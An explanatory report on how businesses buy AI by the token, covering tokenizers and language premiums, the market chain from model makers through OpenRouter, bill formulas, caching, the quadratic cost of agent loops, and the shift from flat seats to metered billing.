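# Business adoption of AI, token-based pricing, and what usage data show about the economy

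## What a token is and how AI services reach businesses

A token is a small piece of text or other data that an artificial intelligence (AI) model reads or writes. Most of these models are large language models, which learn from vast quantities of text and produce answers one token at a time. Firms use them to write software, answer customers or summarise contracts. AI companies bill by the token and quote prices per million tokens. Paying this way is now the norm for organisations with more than a few hundred users, according to Oman Observer's *What are companies getting for all that AI spending?* (2026), a reprint from The New York Times.

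OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to hundreds of AI models, processed 3.13 quadrillion tokens between December 2025 and November 2026, about 25 times as many as in the previous twelve months, according to its *State of AI 2026* (2026). Billing for tokens creates records, and economists have started to search them for signs of how AI is affecting work, companies and national output. How much they can learn from the records depends on what a token is and who buys from whom.

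### How text becomes tokens

A model does arithmetic on numbers, so a separate program, the tokenizer, first cuts the text into pieces from a fixed list (the vocabulary) and replaces each piece with its number on that list. OpenAI's *How to count tokens with Tiktoken* (2022) uses the sentence "tiktoken is great!", tiktoken being the name of the company's own tokenizer. With the vocabulary of OpenAI's model GPT-4o mini, the result is six tokens:

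| Piece | t | ikt | oken | (space)is | (space)great | ! |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 83 | 8251 | 2488 | 382 | 2212 | 0 |

The two common words are one token each, including the space in front, while the rare word is split into three. Spelling, capitals and spaces affect how text is split, so "red" and "Red" can be different tokens. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* estimates that a token in ordinary English is four characters or three-quarters of a word. An earlier OpenAI page, *What are tokens and how to count them?*, gives the length of the US Declaration of Independence as 1,695 tokens.

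The vocabulary is built from a sample of text. The usual method, byte-pair encoding, starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair into a new token until the vocabulary reaches its planned size. Strings that are frequent in the sample therefore get their own tokens. Each maker chooses its own sample and vocabulary size, so the same text gives different token counts in different models. In *The Invisible Language Tax*, Serval (2026) ran 1,997 English news sentences through seven current tokenizers. Six produced 52,000 to 54,000 tokens each, while the seventh, used by Anthropic's Claude models, produced 84,000.

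AI companies also change tokenizers between models. In *What's new in Claude Sonnet 5*, the developer Simon Willison (2026) counted the tokens in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights on two successive Claude models. The English text took 2,356 tokens on Sonnet 4.6 and 3,341 on Sonnet 5, a rise of 42%, while the count for the Chinese text hardly changed. Anthropic gives a typical rise of about 30%. It charges $2 per million input tokens for Sonnet 5, a third less than the $3 it charges for Sonnet 4.6. Because the same text uses more tokens, sending it is only about 13% cheaper at Anthropic's typical figure and about 5% cheaper at Willison's English count. Anthropic did not cut the price when it changed the tokenizer earlier, with Claude Opus 4.7. Summerville, in *Opus 4.7's New Tokenizer*, followed OpenRouter customers who switched to that model from the previous version and found that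 their costs rose by 12 to 27%, except on short prompts.

Language makes a larger difference still. Researchers call the ratio between the token count of a text in some language and the count of the same text in English the tokenization premium. A premium of 2 means that the same content costs twice as much money under per-token pricing, as *Inherited Weights* (2026) spells out, and takes up twice as much of the limited space a model has for its input. Serval's measurements on translated news include these:

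| Language | OpenAI (o200k) | Alibaba (Qwen3) | Google (Gemma 3) | Mistral (Tekken) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1.36 | 1.56 | 1.41 | 1.31 |
| Chinese (simplified) | 1.26 | 1.03 | 1.09 | 1.40 |
| Hindi | 1.61 | 4.56 | 1.34 | 1.84 |
| Khmer | 3.24 | 6.27 | 2.43 | 14.32 |

French needs more tokens than English partly because the text is longer: the French translations had 18% more characters than the English originals. The rest of the premium comes from the tokenizer's vocabulary. Serval trained a series of small tokenizers that differed only in how much French the training sample held. With no French in the sample, French needed about 1.8 times as many tokens as English on a test set, and with a quarter of the sample in French, it needed 1.17 times as many. A language's script does not fully determine its premium. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026) found that Bengali needed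 1.56 times as many tokens as English on GPT-4o's tokenizer and about 4.5 times as many on two open-weight ones, but the highest GPT-4o premium in its set of languages was for Yoruba, which uses the Latin alphabet. The figures also vary with the translation. In *Inherited Weights*, two Brazilian Portuguese versions of the same declaration had ratios of 1.22 and 1.15, so small gaps between languages mean little, but a three- or fourfold difference between tokenizers is too large to dismiss in this way.

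### From the model maker to the customer

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) describes the market as a vertical chain. Model makers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and China's DeepSeek, are at the top and train the models. Inference providers come next. Inference means running a trained model to answer requests, and it requires large clusters of specialised chips. Some companies do both. Google runs its models in its own cloud, and Anthropic sells Claude directly and through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

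How many providers compete to sell access to a model depends on whether it is closed or open-weight. Only the maker of a closed model decides who may run it and at what price. Anyone may download an open-weight model's parameters, the numbers set during training, so any company with enough chips can sell access to it. Demirer and colleagues found more than 20 providers serving some open-weight models. The number of providers on OpenRouter rose from 27 in early 2025 to 90 by the end of that year, and has since reached 131.

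Marketplaces, or aggregators, sit between providers and customers, and OpenRouter is the leading one. It gives developers access to every model it lists through a single API, the interface through which one company's software sends requests to another's. OpenRouter passes each request to a provider, tries the next provider if the first returns an error, and deducts the cost from the customer's prepaid credits. It adds no markup to the providers' prices and earns its money mainly from a 5.5% fee on credit purchases. When it announced its sale to the payments company Stripe in August 2026, OpenRouter (2026) said it had more than 10 million developers and companies as customers. The price was over $7 billion, according to Fortune's *Stripe clinches over $7 billion deal to buy AI firm OpenRouter* (2026).

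Researchers use OpenRouter's data because the company records the time, model and number of tokens for every request, though by default not the text. It also publishes *LLM Rankings*, a running table of models by tokens processed. No exchange, futures market or government survey offers similar data on AI prices and spending, and the big model makers release only selected figures about their own customers. Much of the public research on token use therefore relies on this one company's data, but its customers are an unusual group. Michigan Public's *AI tokens could become the kilowatt-hour of the AI age* describes them as probably sophisticated, heavy users who shop around for low prices. The same article puts the OpenRouter data used by one team of economists at around 2% of global AI usage, while the Oman Observer article puts it at 2% of spending. The data exclude purchases made directly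 from model makers, such as a bank's purchases from Anthropic.

The last link in the chain is the software firm that builds another company's model into its own product. GitHub, which hosts programmers' code, sells a coding assistant called Copilot that lets customers choose among models from several makers.

A business can therefore get AI in three main ways. It can buy seats, paying a flat monthly fee for each employee who uses a chatbot or coding tool. It can connect its own systems to a model through the API and pay by the token. It can also use AI built into software it already has, often with no separate line on the invoice. A few firms also rent or buy chips and run open-weight models themselves. According to Storment's *Token Economics* (2026), AI inside other software is the cheapest to start with but the most expensive per token, while the API gives the clearest view of consumption.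 All three routes consume tokens, but usage through seats and built-in AI can be harder to measure because the seller may not share the token count, even with the customer.

### Why sellers meter

One more copy of a spreadsheet program costs its maker next to nothing, so a flat licence fee works however often the buyer uses it. An AI model costs its provider money each time someone uses it. The provider's chips first process the whole prompt, the text the customer sends, in one pass. They then generate the answer one token at a time, running the model again for each. Longer prompts and answers take more computing time and electricity. The token count is a convenient but rough measure of that cost, and providers charge different rates for tokens read, written and reused.

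Flat fees also fail when some customers use far more than others. The widest gap is between people and agents. Agents are models that run in a loop with tools such as a web browser or a code editor, so they make many requests for one task. On OpenRouter in October 2026, the average request contained 86,200 tokens from accounts that behaved like agents and about 3,500 from accounts that behaved like people typing. Conversations averaged 112 turns for the agent-like accounts and six for the human-like ones. Storment cites the head of product for OpenAI's ChatGPT as saying that an unlimited AI plan works no better than an unlimited electricity plan would. In June 2026, GitHub (2026) switched from counting Copilot requests to counting tokens.

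Token prices may not follow costs closely, because AI developers are competing for market share and some may be selling tokens below cost.

### The kilowatt-hour comparison

The comparison with electricity comes from the AI industry. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told an infrastructure conference in 2026 that intelligence would become a utility and that "people buy it from us on a meter", as Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility* reported. The comparison holds in some respects. Firms use up both tokens and electricity as they work, their bills rise with use, and meter readings let outsiders follow activity almost as it happens.

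The comparison with electricity fails because a kilowatt-hour is always 3.6 million joules, while tokens vary. A token can be a whole word or a fragment of one, depending on the tokenizer and the language. It can come from a small model that sorts emails or from one that works through a proof. Storment treats tokens delivered at five per second and at five hundred per second as different goods. Prices differ accordingly. In late November 2026, open-weight models handled 78% of the tokens on OpenRouter, but closed models received nearly three-quarters of the spending.

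A kilowatt-hour measures a fixed quantity of energy, and engineers know roughly how many a given furnace or train needs. Like a token, though, it doesn't measure usefulness, since it can light an operating theatre or an empty car park. The Oman Observer article compares tokens with petroleum, a closer parallel because refiners turn one raw material into many fuels, but describes the same gap. Every fuel converts into a standard unit of heat, whereas nobody agrees on how much energy a token takes or how many tokens a task should take. In June 2026 the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts shared software projects, set up a Tokenomics Foundation to agree on what AI sellers should disclose.

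When a firm's token count doubles, the firm may be doing twice as much work with AI. It may also have switched to a model that writes longer responses, let an agent reread the same files repeatedly, or moved to a model whose tokenizer splits the same text into more tokens.

### Terms from economics

Statements about "AI use" mix up the adoption rate, which is the share of firms that use or pay for AI at all, with intensity, which is how much each of those firms uses. A law firm with a single chatbot subscription and a software company whose agents run continuously each count as one adopter, so adoption can level off while intensity keeps rising.

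Price elasticity is the percentage change in the quantity bought when the price changes by 1%. If the price of tokens falls by 10% and firms buy 20% more, the elasticity is about 2 in size and total spending rises by 8%, since 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08. If they buy only 5% more, the elasticity is about 0.5 and spending falls by 5.5%. Lower prices increase total spending only when the elasticity is greater than one in size. This is an example of the Jevons effect, named after the Victorian economist who noticed that coal use rose as steam engines became more efficient.

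Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity is output relative to all inputs together. In the textbook formula Y = A × Kᵃ × L¹⁻ᵃ, Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, software), L is labour, a is the weight of capital, and A is total factor productivity, the part of output that the inputs do not account for. Studies of single firms often add purchased inputs, a category that includes tokens. If an office needs 100 hours to process 1,000 invoices without AI and 80 hours with it, AI raises its labour productivity by 25%, from 10 invoices an hour to 12.5. But if the tokens cost as much as the wages saved, the office uses as much input as before for the same output, and its total factor productivity is unchanged.

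We can now ask more precise questions about business AI. How much does a finished piece of work cost, rather than a million tokens, and has that cost fallen as fast as list prices? When tokens get cheaper, do firms keep the savings or buy more tokens? How many firms use AI heavily, and how many have only tried it? What work do firms use tokens for, and do the firms that buy them get more output per hour, or more output even after paying for the AI? If some do, do the gains appear yet in share prices or national output, or does most of AI's effect on them so far come from spending on chips and data centres?

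## How an AI bill is calculated

Sellers sort the tokens in each request into classes and set a price for each class. The bill is the sum of price times count:

bill = (input price × input tokens) + (cache-write price × cache-write tokens) + (cache-read price × cache-read tokens) + (output price × output tokens)

OpenAI explains its charges to business customers in the same way. Input tokens are those the model reads, and output tokens are those it writes. A cache write is input that the provider processes and stores for later, and a cache read is input that it retrieves from that store.

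Only two of these terms, input and output, apply to a single request with nothing in the cache. Willison (2026) asks every new model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle, in code that a web browser can display. In November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon used 40 input tokens, at $2 per million, and 20,305 output tokens, at $10 per million. The input cost less than a hundredth of a cent and the output 20.3 cents. Google's introductory discount ended on 1 December, so the same drawing now costs 40.6 cents.

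### Why each class has its own price

A language model takes more chip time to write a token than to read one. For each token, it computes intermediate results that it uses to process later tokens. It can compute these for a whole prompt in one pass because all the text is available from the start, but it has to generate an answer one token at a time. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (Zellinger and Thomson, 2025) represents a language model as a probability distribution p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ), the chance of each possible next token given all the tokens so far. The tenth token of an answer depends on the ninth, so each needs its own run of the model. Every run moves the model's parameters, often hundreds of gigabytes, from the chips' memory to their processors. Reading a long prompt spreads that work over thousands of tokens, while writing produces only one token per run for each customer. Providers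 reduce the difference by generating answers for many customers in the same run, but they don't eliminate it.

Many current models write out intermediate steps, called reasoning tokens, before the visible answer. Customers usually don't see these tokens, but they cost the provider as much to generate as any other text, so Google quotes a single output price "including thinking tokens". In the benchmark runs that *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) analysed, reasoning took a median of 94.7% of the spending on generated tokens, though the share was lower where the final answer was long. Customers can often choose a model's effort level. Drawing Willison's pelican with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cost 11.6 cents at the "high" setting and 88.7 cents at "max", with the same prompt and price per token.

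Cached input is cheap because the provider skips most of the computation. The intermediate results for a token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so when two requests begin with the same text, the provider can load the saved results for that text instead of computing them again. Reuse stops at the first difference between the prompts, so a firm that puts the current time at the top of its instructions loses the discount on everything below it.

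Storage takes up memory, so many sellers charge extra for it. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists a cache write at 1.25 times the input price for five minutes of storage and twice the input price for an hour. A cache read costs a tenth of the input price on most of its models and less on the newest. Without caching, a firm that asks two questions about the same long contract pays for the contract twice. With the five-minute cache, it pays 1.25 + 0.1 = 1.35 times the price of sending the contract once. With the one-hour cache, it pays 2.1 times that price for two questions, slightly more than without caching, but 2.2 times instead of 3 for three questions. On some models, Google instead charges for storage by the hour, at $0.50 per million tokens per hour for Gemini 3.8 Flash, plus the price of each read.

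### List prices and surcharges

The table gives standard prices in dollars per million tokens at the start of December 2026, from OpenAI's *Flagship models*, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and Google Cloud's price list. The Opus 5.5 row is from Anthropic's October price list, and the cache-write price for Fable 5.2 assumes Anthropic's usual multiplier of 1.25.

| Model | Input | Cache write (shortest) | Cache read | Output |
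|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 8.00 | 10.00 | 0.40 | 40.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 2.00 | 2.50 | 0.10 | 10.00 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 8.00 | 10.00 | 0.20 | 40.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.00 | 5.00 | 0.20 | 20.00 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 4.00 | no surcharge | 0.20 | 20.00 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 1.50 | no surcharge until 12 January 2027 | 0.075 | 7.50 |

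The price of output is exactly five times the price of input on all six models. The providers' own cost ratio must vary with prompt length and the load on the chips, so the fixed ratio is a commercial simplification. The cheapest models Willison lists are OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, both at $0.10 for input and $0.50 for output, an eightieth of the price of Fable 5.2.

Customers pay less if they can wait and more if they want faster responses. All three companies halve their prices for batch requests, which the provider may run whenever it has chips to spare. OpenAI also sells two slower services for background work, at 30% off for completion within two hours and 40% off within eight. Google's priority rate for Gemini 3.8 Flash is 1.8 times the standard rate. Fast mode doubles the price of Fable 5.2 for output up to 2.5 times as fast, and OpenAI also charges double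 for its fast mode. OpenAI's fastest service, Ultrafast, costs three times the standard rate and will cost six times the standard rate from March 2027.

Location and prompt length can also change the rate. OpenAI and Anthropic add 10% when a customer requires processing in a particular region, such as the United States. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra doubles the input price and raises the output price by 50% when a prompt exceeds 272,000 tokens. The higher rates apply to every token in the request. On Claude Haiku 5.5, both prices rise fivefold above 100,000 tokens.

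Tools add both fees and tokens to a bill. OpenAI and Anthropic charge one cent per web search, and the pages it finds count as input. Anthropic estimates that an average web page is about 2,500 tokens and a research paper about 125,000. The descriptions that tell a model how to use a tool also count as input. For Anthropic's browser tool, they add about 6,600 tokens to every request, even if the model never opens the browser.

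### What an agent's task costs

At each step of an agent's loop, the model reads the history of the task and writes a command for a tool. The command and its result become part of the history. The next request sends the whole history again, because the model retains no information between requests. Google Cloud similarly warns users of its live voice service that each new turn includes a charge for the tokens from all previous turns.

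Take an agent that needs 40 steps to fix a fault in a program. It starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and code, and each step adds 1,500 tokens to the history: 500 that the model writes and 1,000 that the tools return. With B for the starting context, a for the addition per step and n for the number of steps, the first step reads B tokens, the second B + a, and the last B + (n − 1)a. The sum is

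total input = nB + a × n(n − 1)/2 = 40 × 20,000 + 1,500 × 780 = 1,970,000 tokens

The model writes only 40 × 500 = 20,000 tokens. OpenAI's list prices for GPT-5.5 are $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, so the task costs $9.85 for input plus $0.60 for output, or $10.45 in total.

Nearly all of that input is repetition. Only 78,500 tokens are new to the model: the initial 20,000 and the 1,500 that each of the 39 later steps brings. If the provider caches the rest, charges a tenth of the input price for cache reads and adds nothing for cache writes, the bill falls by more than 80%:

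| Class | Tokens | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 78,500 | $0.39 | $0.39 |
| Repeated input | 1,891,500 | $9.46 | $0.95 |
| Output | 20,000 | $0.60 | $0.60 |
| Total | 1,990,000 | $10.45 | $1.94 |

A 25% surcharge on cache writes would add only ten cents. But if the cache expires while the agent waits for a manager's approval before its last step, the input for that step costs 39 cents instead of 5.

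Long tasks cost disproportionately more because the formula contains the square of the number of steps. Doubling an agent's steps from 40 to 80 more than triples the cost without caching, to $32.90, and raises it about two and a half times with caching, to $4.99. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, found that agents fixing software used about 1,200 times as many tokens as conversations about code and 3,500 times as many as single coding questions. They attributed the gap to "exponential growth" of input, but the growth is quadratic when each step adds the same amount.

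Studies disagree about which class of token costs the most. Bai and colleagues found that input dominated the cost of coding agents even with caching. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) calculated the split at the prices of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. At low effort, cached input was 90% of the tokens and 27% of the cost, while output was under 4% of the tokens and 54% of the cost. The split depends heavily on the cache discount. In the worked example, cache reads cost a tenth of the input price and make up about half of the bill. At the prices of Claude Fable 5.2, where cache reads cost a fortieth of the input price, they would make up a fifth of the bill and output about two-fifths. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have the same input and output prices, but the task would cost $1.96 on Fable 5.2 and $2.34 on Astra if both used the same number of tokens.

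### Price per token and cost per task

In April 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.5 at twice the price of GPT-5.4. The price per million tokens rose from $2.50 to $5 for input and from $15 to $30 for output. *GPT-5.5 Price Increase* (Summerville, 2026) used OpenRouter's request logs to measure what customers actually paid. It studied users who had sent more requests to GPT-5.4 than to any other model before the launch and then made GPT-5.5 their main model. It compared their requests on 21–23 April with those on 25–28 April, excluding launch day, cancelled requests and anything with images, audio or files. Both models split text into tokens in the same way, so the tokenizer could not distort the comparison.

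| Prompt length (tokens) | Change in median answer length | Cost per million tokens, GPT-5.4 | Cost per million tokens, GPT-5.5 | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2,000 | +7% | $4.89 | $9.37 | +92% |
| 2,000–10,000 | +52% | $2.25 | $3.81 | +69% |
| 10,000–25,000 | −32% | $1.42 | $2.15 | +51% |
| 25,000–50,000 | −19% | $1.02 | $1.65 | +62% |
| 50,000–128,000 | −28% | $0.74 | $1.10 | +49% |
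| Over 128,000 | −34% | $0.71 | $1.31 | +85% |

Costs rose by 49 to 92%, less than the 100% that the price list implied. Summerville attributes this to GPT-5.5 giving shorter answers to long prompts, but that is probably only part of the reason. Answers to prompts of 2,000 to 10,000 tokens got longer, which should have pushed the increase above 100%, but costs for those prompts rose by only 69%. For long prompts, the answer is a small part of the bill. At the average GPT-5.4 rate, a request with an 80,000-token prompt cost about 6 cents, of which an answer of median length (188 tokens) accounted for 0.3 cents. Shortening that answer by 28% saves very little, although a few answers much longer than the median may matter more. A larger share of cached input after the switch could also explain the smaller increase. The first period ran from Tuesday to Thursday and the second from Saturday to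 Tuesday, so the mix of work may have changed along with the model. Summerville doesn't give the number of users or requests.

Cost per million tokens also leaves out how many tokens a job takes. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm that runs the same tests on each model, found that moving from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 raised the cost of running them by only 20%, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 costs 49 to 92 percent more than its predecessor*. A buyer who wants to know the price of a finished job needs this kind of figure, although benchmarks differ from office work.

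The firm's results from October, which Willison reproduces, show how far the two measures can diverge:

| Model and effort setting | List price, input / output | Cost of running the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | $2 / $10 (introductory) | $2,407 |
| GPT-6 Astra, max | $10 / $50 | $5,324 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, max | $2 / $10 | $7,260 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, max | $4 / $20 | $8,708 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, max | $10 / $50 | $13,129 |

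Sonnet 5.5's list price is a fifth of GPT-6 Astra's, but it cost 36% more to run. Some of the difference comes from Anthropic's tokenizer, which splits the same text into more tokens, and most of the rest comes from how much text each model writes and rereads. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) cites a study by Chen and colleagues in which the model with the lower list price cost more in about a third of 336 comparisons. Spending more did not reliably produce better results. Argon, Astra and Fable 5.1 all scored 53 on the index, at costs that differed more than fivefold, while Opus 5.5 scored 58.

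The bill also depends on the harness, the program that gives a model its tools and manages its history. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites a comparison in which the cost of adding one finished feature to a program varied about 2.5-fold between harnesses, with the same model, feature and acceptance standard. Using fewer tokens does not always lower the bill. In another experiment the paper cites, researchers removed 38.4% of the tokens that tools returned to an agent, but its cost rose by 6.8% because the agent took extra steps to work out what was missing and read it again.

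A low-cost attempt still adds to the bill when it fails. Google Cloud doesn't charge for most requests that end in a technical error, but it does charge for wrong answers, because those requests were completed. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, an agent working at low effort from an original bug report fixed one fault in 47% of runs, so a firm would pay for about two runs per fix. At higher effort, the agent fixed it in 99% of runs.

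Zellinger and Thomson include failure in the price. They define the cost of a request as

total cost = token cost + (price of delay × delay) + (price of an error × chance of an error)

One study puts the cost of an error in a medical diagnosis at about $333, which is a typical malpractice payout of $500,000 times a 1-in-1,500 chance that a mistake leads to a lawsuit. At that cost, lowering a model's error rate by one percentage point is worth $3.33 per diagnosis, many times what most single requests cost in tokens. The estimate leaves out harm to patients, so it is low if anything. In the same study, reasoning models were the better buy on hard mathematics questions as soon as a mistake cost more than one cent. Adding a cost of $10 per minute of delay raised that threshold to $10. This suggests that firms should worry less about token prices where mistakes are expensive than where mistakes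 are cheap and volume is large.

### Why bills are hard to predict

A firm knows how long its prompt is before sending it, but not how long the model's answer will be. Alavi, Nozari and Luangrath (2025), in *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption*, tested whether the tone of a request changes the length of the answer. They drew 20,000 English prompts from a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo labelled each prompt polite or not polite, then rewrote it in the opposite tone, for example by adding or removing "Can you please" before "find me a stevia-free chocolate protein powder". The researchers kept the 15,961 pairs in which the two versions differed by at most five tokens, sent both versions to GPT-4-Turbo, and counted the tokens in each answer.

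Answers to polite prompts averaged 483 tokens, and answers to the others averaged 496. After adjusting for prompt length, the researchers estimated the difference at 14 tokens, or about 3%. They also had 401 people read prompts and answers and rate the quality on a seven-point scale. The average rating was 5.26 for polite prompts and 5.37 for the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. These ratings covered only 20 pairs of prompts, none of them technical.

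At the researchers' assumed price of $12 per million tokens, 14 tokens cost less than a fiftieth of a cent. Alavi and colleagues estimate $11 million a month in extra revenue for OpenAI, but that figure depends on assuming 2.2 billion requests a day and comparing a world where every prompt is polite with one where none is. The effect may be different today because GPT-4-Turbo is an old model that does no separate reasoning. The effect of "please" matters less for budgets than the overall variation in answer length, which had a standard deviation of over 290 tokens. Tone and prompt length together explained less than 1% of that variation, and the type of task had a much larger effect than tone.

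Asking a model for a shorter answer controls the length only roughly. When Alavi and colleagues asked "What is earthing?" and requested answers of 100, 150, 200, 250 and 300 tokens, they got 118, 152, 211, 237 and 306. A firm can also set a hard limit on output, which caps the cost but may cut the answer off mid-sentence.

The cost of an agent's work is much harder to predict than the cost of a single answer, because nobody knows in advance how many steps the agent will take. Bai and colleagues ran eight models on 500 real software faults, four times each. For the same model and the same fault, the most expensive run cost about twice as much as the cheapest on average, and in extreme cases it used 30 times as many tokens. Success rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next cheapest and then levelled off. In the expensive runs, agents more often opened and edited the same files repeatedly.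 Agents also tended to keep going when they were stuck. On the 100 faults that no model could fix, Moonshot's Kimi-K2 used about two million more tokens per task than on those that every model fixed, while GPT-5 used under half a million more.

Human estimates of difficulty are not much help in setting a budget. Professional developers estimated how long each fault would take a person to fix, but their ratings correlated only modestly with the token counts (a rank correlation of 0.32, where 1 would be a perfect match). About 7% of the faults rated at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average fault rated at over an hour.

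Bai and colleagues also asked the models to look at the task and forecast their own token use before starting. The correlation between forecast and actual use was at most 0.39, and the forecasts from all the models were too low. Such forecasts can flag a job that is likely to be expensive, but they are too weak to support a fixed quote. An agent's next step depends on what its tools return, so some of the information needed for a forecast doesn't exist until the agent is working. *TokenCast* (2026) therefore updates its forecast of the tokens an agent still needs after each call to the model.

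## How sellers package tokens into subscriptions, credits and contracts

Neither the customer nor the seller can forecast an agent's bill with much confidence, so their contract has to settle who pays when use is heavier than expected. The main forms of sale settle it differently:

| Form of sale | What the customer pays | Who bears the cost of heavy use |
|---|---|---|
| Flat seat | A fixed monthly fee per user | The seller |
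| Seat with a usage limit | A fixed monthly fee per user, up to a cap on use | The seller up to the cap, then the customer, who waits or buys more |
| Prepaid credits | A balance in advance, which use draws down | The customer, but never beyond the balance |
| Pure metering | An invoice for the tokens used | The customer, without limit unless it sets one |
| Committed spend | A promised total, in return for better terms | The customer, who also bears the cost of light use |
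| Payment per result | A price for each acceptable answer or finished job | The seller |

OpenAI sells ChatGPT Business by the seat and limits how much each user can use it. On an annual contract, a standard seat costs $20 per month and a premium seat with higher limits costs $100. Firms whose staff need more can buy credits. The limits cap OpenAI's potential loss, which is largest if every user reaches them.

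Companies that sign up for Anthropic's Enterprise plan on their own pay for usage in advance, while those that buy through its sales staff get a monthly invoice, according to Anthropic's *How am I billed for my Enterprise plan?*. In a prepaid company, all employees share one balance, so one person's heavy use can cut off everyone until an administrator buys more credits. In an invoiced company, heavy use increases the bill instead, unless the company has set a spending limit.

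The AI consultancy Addepto says that customers who commit to spending more than $1 million to $5 million a year on an API can get discounts of 30 to 40% or more. At 30% off, a $2 million commitment buys tokens with a list price of about $2.86 million. The customer saves money compared with paying list price for what it uses only if it uses more than 70% of those tokens.

Payment per result protects the customer from bad work as well as from heavy use. Under ordinary token pricing, users pay regardless of the answer's quality, as *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts* (2024) points out, whereas under a "threshold contract" they pay only if the quality is high enough. A seller can approximate this by regenerating unsatisfactory answers free of charge, but it then pays for the failed attempts. Somebody also has to judge what is acceptable, and a customer who can reject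 work for free has a reason to be strict. Payment per result therefore suits jobs with a clear test of success.

### Why flat fees break down

Suppose a seller has 100 subscribers at $20 a month. Sixty are light users, who each cost the seller $5 a month in tokens, and forty are regular users, who each cost $20. The average cost is $11, so the plan makes money. Then five of the regular users start running agents all day, and each of them now costs $800 a month. With caching, $800 covers about 400 of the 40-step agent tasks costed earlier, or roughly 20 per working day.

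| Type of user | Number | Monthly token cost per user | Most each would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 60 | $5 | $30 |
| Regular | 35 | $20 | $100 |
| Running agents | 5 | $800 | $1,000 |

The average cost per seat is now $50, and the seller loses $3,000 a month. If it raises the fee to $50, the light users leave, because the service is worth only $30 to them. The forty who remain cost the seller an average of $117.50 each. If the seller raises the fee to that amount, the regular users leave too, and the last five have to pay $800 each. The seller has lost 95 customers who would each have paid several times what they cost to serve. Economists call this adverse selection, a familiar problem in health insurance. Metering avoids it because the light users can pay for $5 worth of tokens and stay.

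Flat fees also encourage waste. A subscriber who pays nothing extra for another task has no reason to skip one that is worth ten cents to them but uses $2 of tokens. The software developer Julien Danjou reported using $200 to $400 worth of Claude tokens a day on a $200-a-month plan, and over $8,000 worth in one month at API prices. Anthropic lost less on him than the difference between that amount and his fee if its API prices include a profit margin.

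When an employer buys all the seats, light users can't cancel individually, and their fees help pay for the heavy users. Elisity, a cybersecurity company, has a flat-rate team subscription for 150 users. Its chief marketing officer, Charlie Treadwell, says in the Oman Observer article that spending would quadruple if the supplier charged by the token. The flat plan gives Elisity tokens at about a quarter of the metered price, which is a large discount but much smaller than Danjou's. Treadwell added that the company would have to reconsider its use, so quadrupling is probably an upper bound. If Elisity halved its token use, for example, its bill would only double.

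Sellers can limit the damage by offering such plans only to small customers. Anthropic's Team plan covers 2 to 150 people, according to Runbear, a software vendor, and larger organisations must use the metered Enterprise plan.

### From seats to meters

Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, changed its $20 Pro plan in June 2025. The plan had allowed 500 requests a month to other companies' models, with Anthropic's Sonnet models counting double. Cursor said it made the change because the hardest requests cost "an order of magnitude more than simple ones" (quoted in Willison, *Cursor*). The new plan gave subscribers $20 worth of the leading models at API prices, plus unlimited use of Cursor's autocomplete and a mode called Auto. Many subscribers did not understand the change, and some ran up unexpected charges. On 4 July, Cursor (2025) apologised for communicating it badly and promised refunds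 for the previous three weeks.

GitHub gave much the same reason when it moved Copilot to token billing a year later. A quick question and a coding session of several hours could cost the user the same, and GitHub had been absorbing much of the difference. Seat prices didn't change, but each seat now includes credits equal to its monthly price, $19 for Business and $39 for Enterprise, which employees use up at the published API rates. A seat is therefore now mostly a prepaid balance, though code completions don't use credits. Companies can pool credits across their staff and choose whether to pay for more when the pool is empty. GitHub also stopped letting users continue on a cheaper model after reaching their limit.

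Anthropic's older Standard and Premium Enterprise seats included a usage allowance. At their next renewal, customers with those seats move to one that includes no usage, and they pay for every token at standard API rates. *Anthropic shifts enterprise billing to token-based pricing* (Tarre, 2026) reported in April 2026 that customers also had to commit to a monthly sum based on Anthropic's estimate of their use. Under those terms, a customer that uses less than the estimate still pays the full sum. Anthropic's billing guide describes monthly invoices for actual consumption and doesn't mention a minimum, so the requirement may apply only to some contracts.

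In April 2026, OpenAI introduced seats for its coding agent, Codex, with no fixed fee or rate limits, billed entirely by the token. In June it stopped offering new seats of this kind on its Business plan, according to an update to OpenAI's *Codex now offers pay-as-you-go pricing for teams* (2026). Smaller firms went back to choosing between seats with limits. Large customers can still sign token-based Enterprise agreements, which are billed in dollars at contracted rates, according to OpenAI's *Flexible pricing for the Enterprise, Edu, and Business plans*.

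### The theory of menu pricing

*Menu Pricing of Large Language Models* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin, 2025, revised March 2026) works out which plans would earn a seller the most. This is hard because every customer uses AI for a different mix of tasks, and the seller can see neither the mix nor what each task is worth to the customer.

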